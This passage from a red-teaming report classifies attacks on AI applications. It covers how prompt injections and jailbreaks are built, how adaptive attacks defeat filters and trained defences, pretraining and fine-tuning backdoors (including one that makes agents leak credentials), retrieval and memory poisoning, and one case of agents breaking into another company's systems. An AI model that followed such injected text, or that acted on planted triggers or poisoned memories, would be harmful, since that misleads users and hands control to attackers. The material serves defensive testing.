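The classification can also depend on whose system it concerns. Cisco recounts a July 2026 report by OpenAI that its agents, running with reduced safeguards, had broken into part of the infrastructure of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. People had set the objective, but the agents chose and combined the actions themselves. This was a failure of agent autonomy for OpenAI and an intrusion for Hugging Face, whose security team could classify the steps like those of any other intrusion. Lindqvist and Jonsson's scheme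 takes the system owner's viewpoint, and the same approach works here, with each owner classifying what happened to its own system.

### Where the categories appear in other schemes

The next table matches each category to its nearest equivalent in the published schemes. The matches are judgements, and several are partial. The ATLAS column uses tactics, which change more slowly than techniques. MITRE added the newest tactic, lateral movement, in October 2025.

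| Category | NIST, generative AI | ATLAS tactics | OWASP LLM Top 10 (2026) | OWASP Agentic Top 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction | Prompt injection; indirect prompt injection | Initial access | Prompt injection | Agent goal hijack |
| Data and retrieval | Data poisoning | AI attack staging; persistence | Data and model poisoning; vector and embedding weaknesses | Memory and context poisoning |
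| Tool | Supply chain attacks | Execution | Supply chain | Agentic supply chain vulnerabilities |
| Agent | No separate entry | Persistence | Excessive agency (partial) | Agent goal hijack; memory and context poisoning |
| Identity | No separate entry | Credential access; privilege escalation; lateral movement | Excessive agency (partial) | Identity and privilege abuse; insecure inter-agent communication |
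| Multimodal | No separate entry | Defense evasion | Prompt injection, for images and audio | No separate entry |
| Disclosure | Privacy attacks, such as prompt and data extraction | Collection; exfiltration | Sensitive information disclosure; hidden context exposure | No separate entry |
| Availability | Availability attacks | Impact | Unbounded consumption | Cascading failures (partial) |

Some OWASP entries have no row in the table. Misinformation and rogue agents are left out because they can occur without an attacker. Tool misuse and unexpected code execution describe what an agent does after something else has gone wrong, so they fit the effect field better than any category. Improper output handling is the fault in the last step of EchoLeak. Human-agent trust exploitation is a gap in the categories, because it isn't a multimodal failure when a person reads exactly what the model wrote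 and believes a false explanation.

### What makes a taxonomy good

Howard and Longstaff, drawing on earlier work by Amoroso, give six criteria for a satisfactory taxonomy. Its categories should be mutually exclusive and exhaustive, so that each item fits exactly one. They should also be unambiguous, and repeated classification should give the same result whoever does it. People in the field should find the categories acceptable, and the taxonomy should be useful. Howard and Longstaff add that a taxonomy only approximates reality and should be expected to fall short on some of these criteria.

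The most familiar requirement is that categories be mutually exclusive. Bishop and Bailey (1996), in *A Critical Analysis of Vulnerability Taxonomies*, start from biology, where two animals of the same species always end up in the same groups. The same software flaw, however, can fall into different categories depending on the layer of the system at which someone describes it. The eight categories have the same weakness, because they are exclusive only once testers agree where one step ends and the next begins. Reddy and Gujral, for example, found six steps in EchoLeak, whereas the table above has four.

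The criteria can conflict. Howard and Longstaff acknowledge that most attacks each fit clearly into one category when sorted only by whether they corrupt information, leak it or deny service, but they object that a defender learns very little from three categories. A red team needs categories fine enough that two findings in the same category call for similar tests. Finer categories are harder to apply consistently, and researchers have now measured how much consistency is lost.

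### Whether labellers agree

Iyer, Jamshidi and colleagues (2026), in *Talk is (Not) Cheap*, extracted attacks from 932 research papers and arranged them in a taxonomy with 507 leaves (its narrowest categories). They placed each leaf in one of 24 cells, one for each combination of four targets and six techniques. Two experts independently classified 115 attacks and agreed on the cell in 86.1% of cases and on the leaf in 70.4%.

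Some agreement happens by chance, and a statistic called Cohen's kappa corrects for it. Kappa is κ = (p − c) / (1 − c), where p is the observed agreement and c is the agreement expected by chance. For the cells, kappa was 0.84, which implies a chance agreement of about 13%. With 507 leaves, chance agreement is so rare that kappa, at 0.70, is almost the same as the observed agreement.

Both experts reviewed labels that a language model had proposed, which probably made their answers more similar. In 29 of their 34 disagreements about leaves, one expert accepted the proposed leaf and the other wanted a more specific one nearby. Disagreements about cells were most common for information disclosure (6 of 15 samples) and service disruption (4 of 15), which correspond to the two categories here that are defined by effects. For example, one expert could label the extraction of documents from a search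 system as hijacking and the other as a leak. A record with separate fields for mechanism and effect can hold both labels.

Written rules also help. Iyer and colleagues use one to separate unsafe output from hijacking. An attack counts as unsafe output if it succeeds when the model produces harmful text, and as hijacking if it succeeds when the model carries out an action. After discussing their disagreements, partly using this rule, the experts agreed on 89.6% of cells. Agreement between models also falls as categories become finer. When Iyer and colleagues had a second model classify 200 attacks, it matched the first on 94.5% of targets, 80.5% of cells and 63.0% of leaves.

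Damianakis and Psounis report higher numbers for PIAtlas, but these measure agreement between a language model and one person. The model labelled thousands of injected texts, and the first author labelled 300 of them without seeing the model's answers. Their labels matched with a micro-F1 of 0.97 for the six classes and 0.92 for the 34 techniques. Micro-F1 pools the labels from all records. If two labellers share 97 labels and each gives three that the other does not, the score is 0.97.

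This shows that a model can apply the rules much as one of their inventors does, but two people who had no part in writing them might agree less. The class score is also higher because about 99% of the texts in the collection belong to the instruction manipulation class, where agreement is almost automatic.

Cisco made a more drastic change for consistency. It merged prompt injection and jailbreaks into one objective because researchers would disagree on the hardest cases, and it kept the finer distinctions at lower levels. It also wrote detailed specifications, with examples on both sides of each boundary, for a model to apply in full to every decision. The drawback is that a total for the merged objective no longer shows whether an attacker broke the shop's rules or the model's safety training.

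Nobody has measured how consistently people assign findings to the eight categories used here. A red team can do this with little effort before it starts counting findings. Two members classify the same 20 findings separately, compare their answers and write a rule for each disagreement.

### Whether the list can be complete

Howard and Longstaff quote security researcher Fred Cohen's view that the number of things that can go wrong with information systems is potentially infinite. Recent research on AI attacks seems to support this. Iyer and colleagues report a novelty rate of about 18% and conclude that roughly a fifth of newly reported attacks extend the taxonomy. The rate was 26.9% in the second half of 2023, fell to 14.7% a year later and had risen to 20.4% by the first half of 2026.

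Papers in the collection mentioned attacks 6,366 times, and in 18.4% of those mentions the paper presented the attack as its own invention. That share doesn't show how many attacks need a new category, because an invention can still fit an existing one. Of 2,521 distinct attacks, 93.6% went into one of the taxonomy's leaves, and Iyer and colleagues dropped the rest after review because they were not attacks or were out of scope. Inconsistent naming can also make old attacks look new. One well-known method, which searches for strings of characters that defeat safety training, appears in the papers under 29 names.

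A good fit does not prove that the categories are complete either, because Iyer and colleagues developed them from the same literature and some leaves are very broad. Sixty leaves each hold ten or more different techniques, and the one for altered images holds 126 attacks. They describe their categories as design choices, and these choices can leave gaps. The cell for information theft by indirect injection contains no leaf, although EchoLeak is that kind of attack. They put most indirect injections under hijacking, and a scheme that allows only one cell per attack cannot also record the theft.

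Damianakis and Psounis tested their six classes against 1,488 categories from the 44 schemes they compared, and none required a seventh class. This is better evidence than fitting the classes to their own data, but 709 of the categories dealt with other matters, such as delivery or the attacker's goal, and so could not have shown that a seventh was needed. They also decided themselves which categories counted. They call their coverage a hypothesis, which would be refuted by a class that works through a new mechanism, does not fit as a technique of an existing class, occurs in at least three independent sources and calls for a different defence.

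Coarse categories can last while techniques multiply because the trust assumptions behind them come from how an application is built. As long as the shop's assistant reads strangers' emails, somebody can try to make it obey one, and each new wording, language or file format is another technique in the same category. The five unauthorised results that Howard and Longstaff listed in 1998 (increased access, disclosure of information, corruption of information, denial of service and theft of resources) still describe most of what an attacker could want from the shop.

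The coarse categories change when the systems change. Cisco added its group for failures of agent autonomy nine months after its first version, as companies gave agents more freedom to act, and Microsoft's seven new failure modes also concern agents. If the shop let its assistant negotiate with suppliers' agents, it would rely on assumptions about those agents that the present definitions may not cover. A team can look for such gaps by keeping a list of findings that fit no category. A single finding may be a labelling problem, but several with the same mechanism and no suitable defence among the existing categories are a reason to add a ninth category.

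## Instruction attacks

An instruction attack uses text to change which instructions a model follows. It breaks the assumption that authorised instructions prevail over everything else in the context. Prompt injection and jailbreaks are both instruction attacks, but they override different authorities.

### Injection and jailbreak

Damianakis and Psounis classify an attack as an injection only if there is an operator's or user's instruction for it to override, however the attack is worded. Developers train models to follow a ranking of instructions. Jailbreaks target the model maker's fixed rules at the top of that ranking, while injections target the levels below.

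If a text submitted to a translation tool makes the tool write computer code, the attack is only an injection. The code may be harmless, and safety training never taught the model to refuse it, but the operator wanted a translation. If someone uses a role-play about a grandmother to request forbidden content from a model with no system prompt, the attack is only a jailbreak. A customer who persuades a shop's support assistant to explain how to build a weapon does both, because the answer breaks the shop's rule to discuss only orders and also gets past the safety training.

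The distinction affects who can fix a weakness. The shop can limit what an injected email achieves by changing its tools and permissions, but only someone who can retrain the model can improve its safety training. The distinction also affects what a test result means. The collection that Damianakis and Psounis assembled includes 24 attack templates from Agent-SafetyBench, a public test set for agents, and 20 of them are jailbreaks. A good score on those would give the shop little evidence about its resistance to hostile emails.

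Researchers also define jailbreaks and injections differently. Nasr and colleagues call an attack a jailbreak when the user works against the model designer's intent, and an injection when somebody else turns the system against the user's intent. A customer who overrides the shop's refund rules fits neither definition well, because the attacker is the user and the rule belongs to the shop rather than the model designer. Comparing results from two papers therefore requires checking which definition each one uses.

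### Six ways to build an injection

Damianakis and Psounis derived the six classes of PIAtlas by holding the attacker's request fixed and asking what else in the text an attacker could change to make the model comply. They describe a model's handling of an instruction as six decisions: what the text means, where it comes from, whether it is an instruction and how it ranks against others, how much weight to give any reasons for obeying, whether the request is acceptable in the model's current role or setting, and what kind of reply to give. Each decision depends on a different part of the text, and each part gives one class.

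A stranger might email a shop's AI assistant to get another customer's address. The simplest such email gives the command directly or presents it as one more step in the assistant's task. Structural spoofing copies the layout of a system message or tool result, so that the command seems to come from the shop's software. Obfuscation encodes, misspells or translates the command. A sender using social engineering claims to be a manager or invents an emergency, while one using scenario framing tells the model that it is playing a character or running in a simulation with other rules. In output coercion, the sender demands a reply in a form that leaves no room for a refusal.

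| Class | What the attacker changes | Model property it exploits | Defence aimed at it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction manipulation | The instruction itself | Training makes models follow instructions, and they separate instructions from data only weakly | Training on ranked instructions; detectors that notice when a model leaves its task |
| Structural spoofing | The apparent source | Models learn to trust the tags and layout of a conversation | Marking or formatting that keeps outside text apart from trusted text |
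| Obfuscation | Legibility | Filters and safety training cover mostly plain text, but models can read far more | Decoding text before checking it; filters for unusual text |
| Social engineering | The reason to comply | Models pick up a susceptibility to social pressure from human writing, and training makes them helpful | Training against persuasion; checking claims of authority outside the prompt |
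| Scenario framing | The situation | Safe behaviour depends partly on the model acting as its usual assistant, and models are good at role-play | Training for the same behaviour in every scenario; limits on personas |
| Output coercion | The form of the response | Models learn fixed formats and tend to continue an answer once it has begun | Checking replies before release; limits on dictating how a reply starts |

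Some attacks look alike but need different defences. Claiming authority through fake tags or a fake tool result is structural spoofing, while making the same claim in ordinary prose is social engineering. Removing fake tags from incoming emails would stop the first but not the second. Assigning the model a character is scenario framing, but a sender who claims a role is using social engineering. Labellers decode any hidden text before applying the other tests, because they need to know what it means.

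The six decisions are a simplified account of behaviour, but research on models' internals supports parts of it. *AUTOPI* (Damianakis and Psounis, 2026) collects this evidence. Ye and colleagues found that models represent text by its style more than by its tags, which is relevant to the apparent source. Other researchers found that particular attention heads, the components that determine which earlier text a model draws on, shift from the original instruction to the injected one. Another group made a model more resistant to persona-based jailbreaks by limiting how far its internal activity could move away from its usual assistant character. Models also seem to represent refusal separately from the judgement that a request is harmful, so an attack on the form of the response could suppress the refusal without changing the judgement. *AUTOPI* cites no comparable evidence for the reason to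 comply.

### Why one attack has several classes

PIAtlas labels pieces of text, so even a short email can have several labels. For example, an attacker can fake a system tag, claim to be a manager and give a command in three consecutive lines. Damianakis and Psounis examined 4,663 attack templates from 13 benchmarks and found that the median template has two classes and three techniques. About 38% of the templates have a single class, and none has more than five.

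Instruction manipulation appears in 99% of the templates, since every injection has to include a request. The classes that disguise a command or control the reply usually have to be combined with a command. Only 4 of the 252 templates with obfuscation used it alone, as did 3 of the 391 with output coercion.

Attackers who face a live defence combine more classes, probably because each layer of defence gives them another problem to solve. LLMail-Inject was a public competition to attack a simulated email assistant protected by filters, marked-up outside text and other defences. In a sample of 4,000 templates from the competition, only 4% used a single class, and structural spoofing, obfuscation and social engineering each appeared in at least two-thirds. But only 1.4% of distinct submissions achieved their objective, so the sample mostly shows what people tried.

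A single construction is often enough against a weaker target. AutoPI is an automated attacker that writes one injection for each of PIAtlas's narrowest categories and then revises the ones that fail. Damianakis and Psounis ran it on AgentDojo, a widely used test set in which agents handle email, bank accounts and travel bookings. It succeeded in 43% of the scenarios against the open-weight model Qwen3.6-35B, and the successful injections from its first pass through the categories had a median length of 31 words.

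Attacks in real incidents have also been simply constructed. Damianakis and Psounis mapped 13 incidents that researchers disclosed between 2024 and 2026, and none needed more than three classes. Instruction manipulation appeared in all 13, structural spoofing in five, and each of the other classes in at most two. The main versions of four of the attacks used only a plain instruction.

In many of the 13, the attackers put their ingenuity into delivering the instruction. Researchers at Brave took over Comet, a browser with a built-in agent, by hiding a plain instruction behind a spoiler tag on Reddit. Others used comments in web pages or code, which models read but people do not see. The set is small and leans towards systems with many tools, so it doesn't show that the rarer classes are harmless. But it suggests that the shop's red team would learn more by trying one plain instruction through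 every entry point than twenty elaborate ones in the chat window.

### Attacks over several turns

A user with an open session can spread an attack over several messages. In a pattern called crescendo, the attacker begins with a harmless request and asks for slightly more each time, so that every answer becomes a reason to give the next. PIAtlas treats this as social engineering through commitment and counts the division into turns as delivery. Labellers classify each turn separately.

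An attacker can also write a single message containing a long invented conversation in which an assistant has already complied many times. This resembles a multi-turn attack but is structural spoofing, because the message imitates a history that never happened. A filter that checks each message separately might catch the fake history, but it may pass every message of a multi-turn attack that escalates gradually.

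Testers therefore have to run the whole conversation against the application, since the last message may do nothing without the earlier ones. They also need to define what counts as an attempt, because ten messages in one session could count as one attempt or ten, which changes the success rate tenfold. Outsiders usually can't hold a conversation with an AI system, but the shop's assistant answers its email, so a stranger who gets a refusal can write back.

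Existing tests cover these attacks thinly. All 41 scenarios in the public release of the Gray Swan competition have a single turn. *GPT-Red* (2026) reports that OpenAI trained its automated attacker less on multi-turn attacks and on jailbreaks for forbidden content. Results for single messages do not necessarily carry over to conversations. Anthropic reports that Claude Mythos 5.1 gave undesirable responses to single harmful requests somewhat more often than the company's other recent models, but did about as well as Mythos 5 over several turns.

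### When attackers adapt

The adaptive attacks by Nasr and colleagues succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of 12 published defences, and they worked against every family of defences tested. Meta SecAlign, a model trained to resist injection, failed against 2% of AgentDojo's fixed attacks but 96% of the adapted ones. Against the defences trained on known attacks, the attacking program succeeded mostly by impersonating system-level instructions, which is structural spoofing in PIAtlas's terms.

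Filters did only slightly better. Nasr and colleagues tested four against an attacking program that had access to each filter's verdict and confidence score. The program beat three filters in more than 90% of cases and the fourth in 71%. Many successful attack texts looked like routine office notes, so a filter strict enough to catch them would also block legitimate messages. Nasr and colleagues still recommend filters as one part of a defence, because filters are easy to add and stop unsophisticated attackers.

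Training a model on a narrow set of attacks can make it more vulnerable to others. Damianakis and Psounis cite an experiment in which researchers trained a model on automatically generated attacks that clustered around two templates. The success rate of an unfamiliar family of attacks then rose from 25.7% to 30.7%. They also report that when Anthropic trained a model to recognise injections in tool results, early versions became more likely to follow instructions planted in text that a user pastes.

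Developers now train models against attackers that adapt. OpenAI trained GPT-Red through self-play, in which an attacking model and the models it attacks improve against each other, and used it to harden GPT-5.6. According to *GPT-Red*, robustness improved when OpenAI increased the attacker's search effort, the computing power for training and the range of training environments together. Schneier quotes a figure of 20.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol, so this training did not make the models immune.

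An adaptive test can show that a defence fails, but not that it will always hold, because a better attacker might still break it. Nasr and colleagues compared their automated search with human attackers on a subset of scenarios. The search succeeded in 69% of them, while the human participants collectively succeeded in all of them. A team that uses only an automated attacker will therefore probably miss some vulnerabilities.

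### Injection results in 2026

Developers publish injection results in system cards, the test reports released with a model. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* gives the main figures for Claude Opus 5. Digital Applied (2026), a company blog, summarises the coding tests for Claude Fable 5. The Gemini figures below are Google's, as reported by Damianakis and Psounis, who tested Claude Haiku 5.5 themselves.

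| Model | Test | Attempts per scenario | Attacker's success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | Gray Swan's indirect injection test | 15 | 2.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Gray Swan's indirect injection test | 15 | 20.0% |
| Claude Opus 5, with two added protections | 129 browser scenarios | Not given | 0% |
| Claude Opus 5, without them | Browser scenarios | Not given | 3.7% |
| Claude Fable 5 | Adaptive attacks on coding agents | 200 | 0.41%, unit not given |
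| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Adaptive attacks on tool use | 150 | 40% of scenarios |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | Adaptive attacks on AgentDojo | Up to 529 | 6 of 97 scenarios |

The rows come from different tests, so only the two Gray Swan results can be ranked against each other. Results within single tests have clearly improved. On the Gray Swan test, Opus 4.8, an earlier Claude model, had a rate of 5.5%. Anthropic called Mythos 5's 2.6% the best score yet, but Opus 5 has since reached 2.0%. Anthropic has now introduced a newer Claude model, Mythos 5.2, whose system card the blogger thezvi reviews in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*.

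The Gray Swan figures probably understate what a determined attacker could do. Damianakis and Psounis point out that Anthropic and Google replay a fixed set of attacks from the public competition. Those attacks were adaptive when people wrote them, but they are not adapted to the model being tested.

The zero for browsing is also compatible with a true success rate of one scenario in 50. If every scenario had the same independent chance p of a successful attack, the chance of seeing no success in 129 scenarios would be (1 − p)^129, which stays above 5% for any p up to about 2.3%. The 3.7% does not correspond to a whole number of scenarios out of 129, which suggests that it is a percentage of attempts.

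The risk implied by Fable 5's 0.41% depends heavily on the missing unit. If it is the share of scenarios in which an attack succeeded within 200 attempts, attackers succeeded in fewer than one scenario in 200. If it is the share of attempts that succeeded, and attempts were independent, an attacker with 200 tries would succeed about 56% of the time. Attempts are rarely independent, so 56% overstates the risk, but a buyer would still need to know the unit before relying on the number.

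A search with a large budget can still miss the strongest attack. Gemini 3.8 Flash withstood a general attacker in 60% of scenarios, but in only 36% when the attacker was restricted to one form of structural spoofing. An attacker who may use every technique should do at least as well as one limited to a single technique, so the general attacker had failed to find its best option. The 60% figure therefore overstated the model's robustness by at least 24 percentage points.

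### Containment or cure

Many specialists think that developers can contain prompt injection but are unlikely to eliminate it. OpenAI said in December 2025 that the problem may never be fully solved, and David C took the same view for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre. Google's *How we estimate the risk from prompt injection attacks on AI systems* makes the narrower claim that no single defence solves the problem entirely. Damianakis and Psounis describe containment as the broad consensus.

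One argument for this view is that trusted and untrusted text share one context with no separation of privileges, and an agent often has to act on outside text to do its job, as *The Landscape of Prompt Injection Threats in LLM Agents* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) explains. The number of possible attacks is a weaker argument on its own. A vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows about 10^250 different texts of 50 tokens, far too many to test, but passwords and encryption can be secure even though the number of possible guesses is also enormous.

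Falling success rates are the best evidence that injection can be solved, and they have led The Decoder to suggest that Opus 5 may have solved it in browsers. But the zero success rate in the browser test depended on two protections in the software around the model. One scans incoming data for hidden instructions, and the other blocks dangerous actions before they happen. The result is good for containment, but some attacks still worked without those protections.

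Such defences limit what an attacker gains from a successful injection. If the payment service enforces the refund limit and the order lookup returns only the current customer's records, a hijacked assistant cannot exceed that limit or reveal another customer's address. Some designs go further and control which data may influence which actions, whatever the model does. Damianakis and Psounis note that these guarantees cover only the flow of control and data. A hostile email could still make the assistant write a false summary of a complaint.

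Two layers are better than one only if they fail on different attacks. Nasr and colleagues got past several combined text filters, probably because such filters check for similar things. A check on the proposed action is more likely to catch what a text filter misses, because a refund to the wrong account looks wrong even if the email that led to it seemed innocent. The Hacker News (2025) reports that Google also makes users confirm risky actions, which helps only if they read what they approve.

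Defences can also make an agent slower, more expensive or less useful. Wang and colleagues tested eight and found none that combined high trustworthiness, high usefulness and low delay. Checks on an agent's actions sometimes tripled the cost or made the agent refuse early, while text filters were cheap but failed against more sophisticated attacks. Many defences had done well on earlier benchmarks by suppressing outside content, because those benchmarks rarely included tasks that depend on it. The shop could block every injection by having its assistant ignore email, but the assistant would then handle no complaints. The shop's red team should therefore run ordinary refund requests alongside the attacks and report both results.

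### What a test has to record

A valid record of an instruction attack includes the instruction it overrode and who gave that instruction. For the shop, the instruction might be the rule that a refund requires a valid claim. Without this information, nobody can tell an injection from a jailbreak, or either one from an assistant that did what its instructions allowed. If the shop has no rule against refunds without a photo, a customer who gets such a refund has found a gap in the policy.

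The record also includes where and how the attacker's text entered the system. "Body of an email from an address with no account" is precise enough for someone to repeat the test, but "prompt injection" isn't. The same words may fail in chat and work in an email, since the model and the filters may treat the two channels differently.

The result should be something that another person can observe. In AgentDojo, a program inspects the simulated bank account or mailbox after each run to see whether the attacker's goal was achieved. The shop's equivalent is an entry in the payment log. The assistant's statement that it has paid a refund is poor evidence, because such statements are sometimes false. A person or a model must judge whether some goals were met, such as hiding the action from the user. Nasr and colleagues warn that attacks can also fool automated judges, and they checked all their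 successes by hand.

Two control runs make the result easier to interpret. In one, the tester sends the same email without the hostile text. If the refund still goes out, the text did not cause it. In the other, the tester gives the attacker's request directly as an authorised instruction. If the assistant cannot issue the refund even when the shop asks for it, a failed attack is not evidence that it resisted. Damianakis and Psounis ran this second control up to 50 times per scenario to find out which injected tasks the target could complete.

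## Data and retrieval attacks

A data and retrieval attack puts false or hostile content into an AI application's training data, retrieval sources or memory. The attack can succeed even if the model follows all its instructions, as with the false returns period in the shop's help article.

An attacker can target the model's training data, the documents it searches, or the notes an agent saves for itself.

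| Store | Who can write to it | Whom the harm reaches | How long it lasts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training data | Authors of web pages that developers collect; suppliers of training examples; the model's publisher | Everyone who uses the model | As long as the model is in use, unless further training removes it |
| Document collection | Staff who edit articles; outsiders, if the application also indexes emails, reviews or web pages | Anyone who asks about the subject | Until someone removes the text and updates the search index |
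| Saved memory | The agent, working from whatever it has just read | Usually one customer or user | Until someone deletes the note and any later notes based on it |

An agent that acts on a false note in its own memory is still taking an agent step under the rules above, but testers can examine that memory much as they would a document collection. Extracting training data from a model is a disclosure attack.

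### Training data

Most research on poisoned training data is about backdoors. Earlier work measured the threat as a percentage of the training data. This made large models look safer, because even 0.1% of a huge data set is more text than most attackers could plant.

Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested that assumption in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, a joint study by Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute. They trained 72 models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), and mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the training text. The documents taught the model to write gibberish after a trigger phrase. The attack failed with 100 documents but worked with 250 at every model size. Those 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the training text for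 the smallest model and 0.00016% for the largest, so the extra clean text did not weaken the attack.

Anthropic limits this finding to simple backdoors that trigger low-stakes behaviour. Souly and colleagues also did not test whether the backdoor survives the later training that turns a raw model into an assistant. In a related experiment, a backdoor that made a model switch languages weakened slowly as training continued on clean text.

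Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, tested a more dangerous behaviour through the whole training process. They trained models of up to 4 billion parameters on poisoned web text, used clean data to turn them into agents, and checked whether a trigger made them issue an attacker's computer command. The attack never succeeded in the five runs with 250 poisoned documents. With roughly 500,000 poisoned documents, or 0.1% of the text, the largest model issued the command in 50.9% of single tries, and at least once in 32 tries for 92.7% of test prompts. With a second kind of trigger, the 32-try rate was only 10.5%.

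Larger models were more vulnerable at that share, with success rates of 13.1% in the smallest model and 92.7% in the largest. But the number of documents predicted success less consistently than it had for gibberish. With the weaker trigger, 50,000 documents gave rates of 0.6%, 20.8% and 0.8% in the small, medium and large models. Each figure comes from a single run, so chance may explain much of the difference.

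The number of poisoned fine-tuning examples an attacker needs also seems to depend on the behaviour being taught. *The 'Sure' Trap* (2025) puts the threshold at about 50 for a backdoor taught through one-word agreements to harmful requests. In *SilentCall* (2026), Pallakonda, Hindsbo and colleagues trained agents to send out the user's credentials alongside their normal work. None of their 161 runs installed the backdoor with fewer than 750 poisoned examples, regardless of their share of the data.

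The attacker in *SilentCall* publishes the model and controls all of its training, so needing 750 examples is no obstacle. That threshold matters more for an outsider. If the shop fine-tunes a model on old support conversations, its customers have written part of the training data, but the shop could notice several hundred suspiciously similar complaints.

Checking suspect data on its own can miss a backdoor. In *Homeopathic Learning*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a model on 5,000 lists of numbers that a copy of the same model had written for a user with a particular name, under instructions to answer in German. The fine-tuned model never answered in German, so a team that examined only those lists would have passed them as harmless. When the researchers added 100,000 similar lists written without the name or the German instruction, the model answered in German to 72.0%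 of prompts containing the name. The clean lists probably let it associate German with the name rather than with number lists in general.

A defender can also watch what the model does. Standard benchmarks did not reveal the backdoor in *SilentCall*, but a monitor that checked each tool call before execution caught every malicious call and wrongly flagged 1.73% of legitimate ones. All the malicious calls contained the same command, so the monitor's performance against other commands is unknown.

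### How a search ranks documents

An outsider may find it easier to reach the document collection than the training data, especially if the application indexes emails or reviews. The application prepares its documents before anyone asks a question. It cuts them into chunks, often a few hundred characters long, and an embedding model turns each chunk into an embedding, or vector of numbers. When a customer asks about returns, the application turns the question into a vector too. It then compares the question's vector q with each chunk's vector c, commonly by cosine similarity:

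sim(q, c) = (q · c) / (|q| |c|)

The result depends on the angle between the vectors and is 1 when they point in the same direction. The search keeps the highest-scoring chunks, perhaps 20. Many applications then use a reranker, a second model that reads the question together with each chunk and selects the best few, perhaps five, for the context. Both scores measure how relevant a chunk is to the question, regardless of whether the chunk is true.

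### The two conditions

An attack through the document collection has to meet two conditions. The search must return the planted text, and the text must then change the answer:

P(success) = P(returned) × P(answer changes, given that the text is returned)

If the search returns the planted text for 30% of relevant questions, and the text changes the answer half the time it appears, the attack succeeds for 15% of questions. A tester who gives the text directly to the model skips the search and reports 50%, more than three times the true rate. Even the 50% may be too high if the tester leaves out the genuine articles, because the planted text is then the only source the model is given.

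If 1,000 customers ask about returns in a month, even a 15% rate means that a single planted article misleads about 150 of them, with no further effort from the attacker.

*Reliability Stress Testing of RAG Retrieval under Query-Relevant Corpus Poisoning* (2026) points out that a planted page can push genuine evidence out of the search results, a harm the calculation omits. The assistant might then guess or fail to answer, even if it never repeats the attacker's claim.

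### Results under realistic retrieval

PoisonedRAG, the best-known attack of this kind, succeeded more than 90% of the time with five planted documents per question, according to *From AI-Generated Content to Agentic Action* (2026). In *When Poison Fails After Retrieval*, Nie, Li and colleagues (2026) reran it with GPT-4o on Natural Questions, a standard set of questions. It succeeded 88.20% of the time when the application searched whole documents without a reranker, but only 13.25% with chunking and reranking. The success rates of two newer attacks fell from 90.17% to 15.13% and from 94.33% to 32.16%. Chunking broke up text that was relevant only as a whole, and the reranker ranked passages higher if they answered the question by themselves.

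Realistic retrieval is still vulnerable despite these low rates. Nie and colleagues designed an attack for the full process, and it succeeded 92.19% of the time. Four published defences reduced that to between 69% and 84%. The attacker could practise on open models similar to the target's reranker, and a determined criminal could download those models too. If the shop's red team tries only PoisonedRAG and it fails, the team has learned mainly that the shop's search differs from the one PoisonedRAG was built for.

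Success rates also depend on how testers score a reply that contains both the false answer and the correct one. In the simpler set-up, GPT-4o's replies contained the correct answer 32.60% of the time and PoisonedRAG's false answer 88.20% of the time. These figures total more than 100%, so if they cover the same questions, at least a fifth of the replies contained both answers. Such replies may do less harm, because a customer who reads that one article gives 90 days and another gives 30 knows to ask again. *Divide and Doubt* (2026) counts a success only if the attacker's answer is present and the correct one is absent. *SilentRetrieval* (2026) uses a model to judge whether the reply endorses the false answer, and also checks whether the effect persists when the question is reworded.

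### A false policy without a command

Suppose the planted article says that the shop refunds damaged goods for 90 days without requiring a photo. The article contains no command and doesn't address the assistant, but the assistant repeats the policy to customers and pays refunds that the shop never meant to offer. This is a data and retrieval attack because the assistant followed the shop's authorised instruction to rely on the help articles, and the failure was in the article.

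If the article instead tells the assistant to approve every refund, an instruction step follows the retrieval step, as in EchoLeak. *InceptionRAG* (2026) similarly treats PoisonedRAG and the planting of explicit instructions as separate attacks. How an attacker words or disguises such an instruction is a matter of construction.

Some sentences are hard to classify as either false content or an instruction attack. "Support staff approve refunds without a photo" is phrased as a statement, but it tells the assistant what to do. A tester can ask whether a new employee who trusted the help articles would make the same mistake. The employee would probably approve the refund, so this is false content. An article that said to ignore all earlier rules and email the customer list to a stranger would puzzle the same employee, so it is an instruction attack.

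An attack's category also depends on where it enters the system. If a customer claims in the chat that the returns period is 90 days, and the assistant uses that figure instead of the one in the help article, no stored content has changed. The step belongs to the instruction category because the customer's text has overridden the shop's instruction to rely on its articles.

The distinction determines which defences can help. Training a model to rank instructions does not protect against a false returns period, and a filter for injected commands won't catch one because it contains no command. Nie and colleagues wrote their planted passages in a neutral, factual style, like the documents around them. The shop can limit who edits its articles, log changes, and have the payment service enforce the actual returns period whatever the articles say.

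### Saved memory

Memory lets an attack outlast the session in which it began, as when the stranger's email made the shop's assistant save a false note about refunds. When the agent later retrieves such a note into its context, the note looks like something the agent learned from its own work.

Memory poisoning has three stages: the agent writes the false memory, a later search returns it, and the agent uses it. *Transferable End-to-End Optimization for Indirect Long-Term Memory Poisoning in LLM Agents* (2026) tests each stage separately. Microsoft's *Updating the taxonomy of failure modes in agentic AI systems* reports that the company's red team often saw memory poisoning over a year of tests, and that one successful injection was enough to affect later sessions. It lists contamination within a single session, an agent attack, as a separate failure.

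Yang, Bullwinkel and colleagues (2026), in *MemoryDojo*, tested five memory systems by adding hostile text to one tool result and then giving the agent a series of ordinary tasks. A-MEM returned the hostile content in 89.84% of later tasks, and the agent acted on it in 23.39% of those, or 21.02% of all later tasks. Graphiti returned it in only 33.43% of later tasks, and the agent acted on it in 23.21% of those, or 7.76% of all later tasks. A test that put the hostile content straight into the context would have rated the two systems as almost equally vulnerable, although the attack affected nearly three times as many tasks with A-MEM.

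A false entry is less likely to be retrieved when the memory already holds many others. When Yang and colleagues first loaded each system with around 50 harmless past conversations, the agent acted on the hostile content in at most 5.32% of later tasks. But the system with the 5.32% rate acted on it at least once in 45.16% of its runs. The shop's assistant could handle most of a customer's requests correctly and still pay one improper refund.

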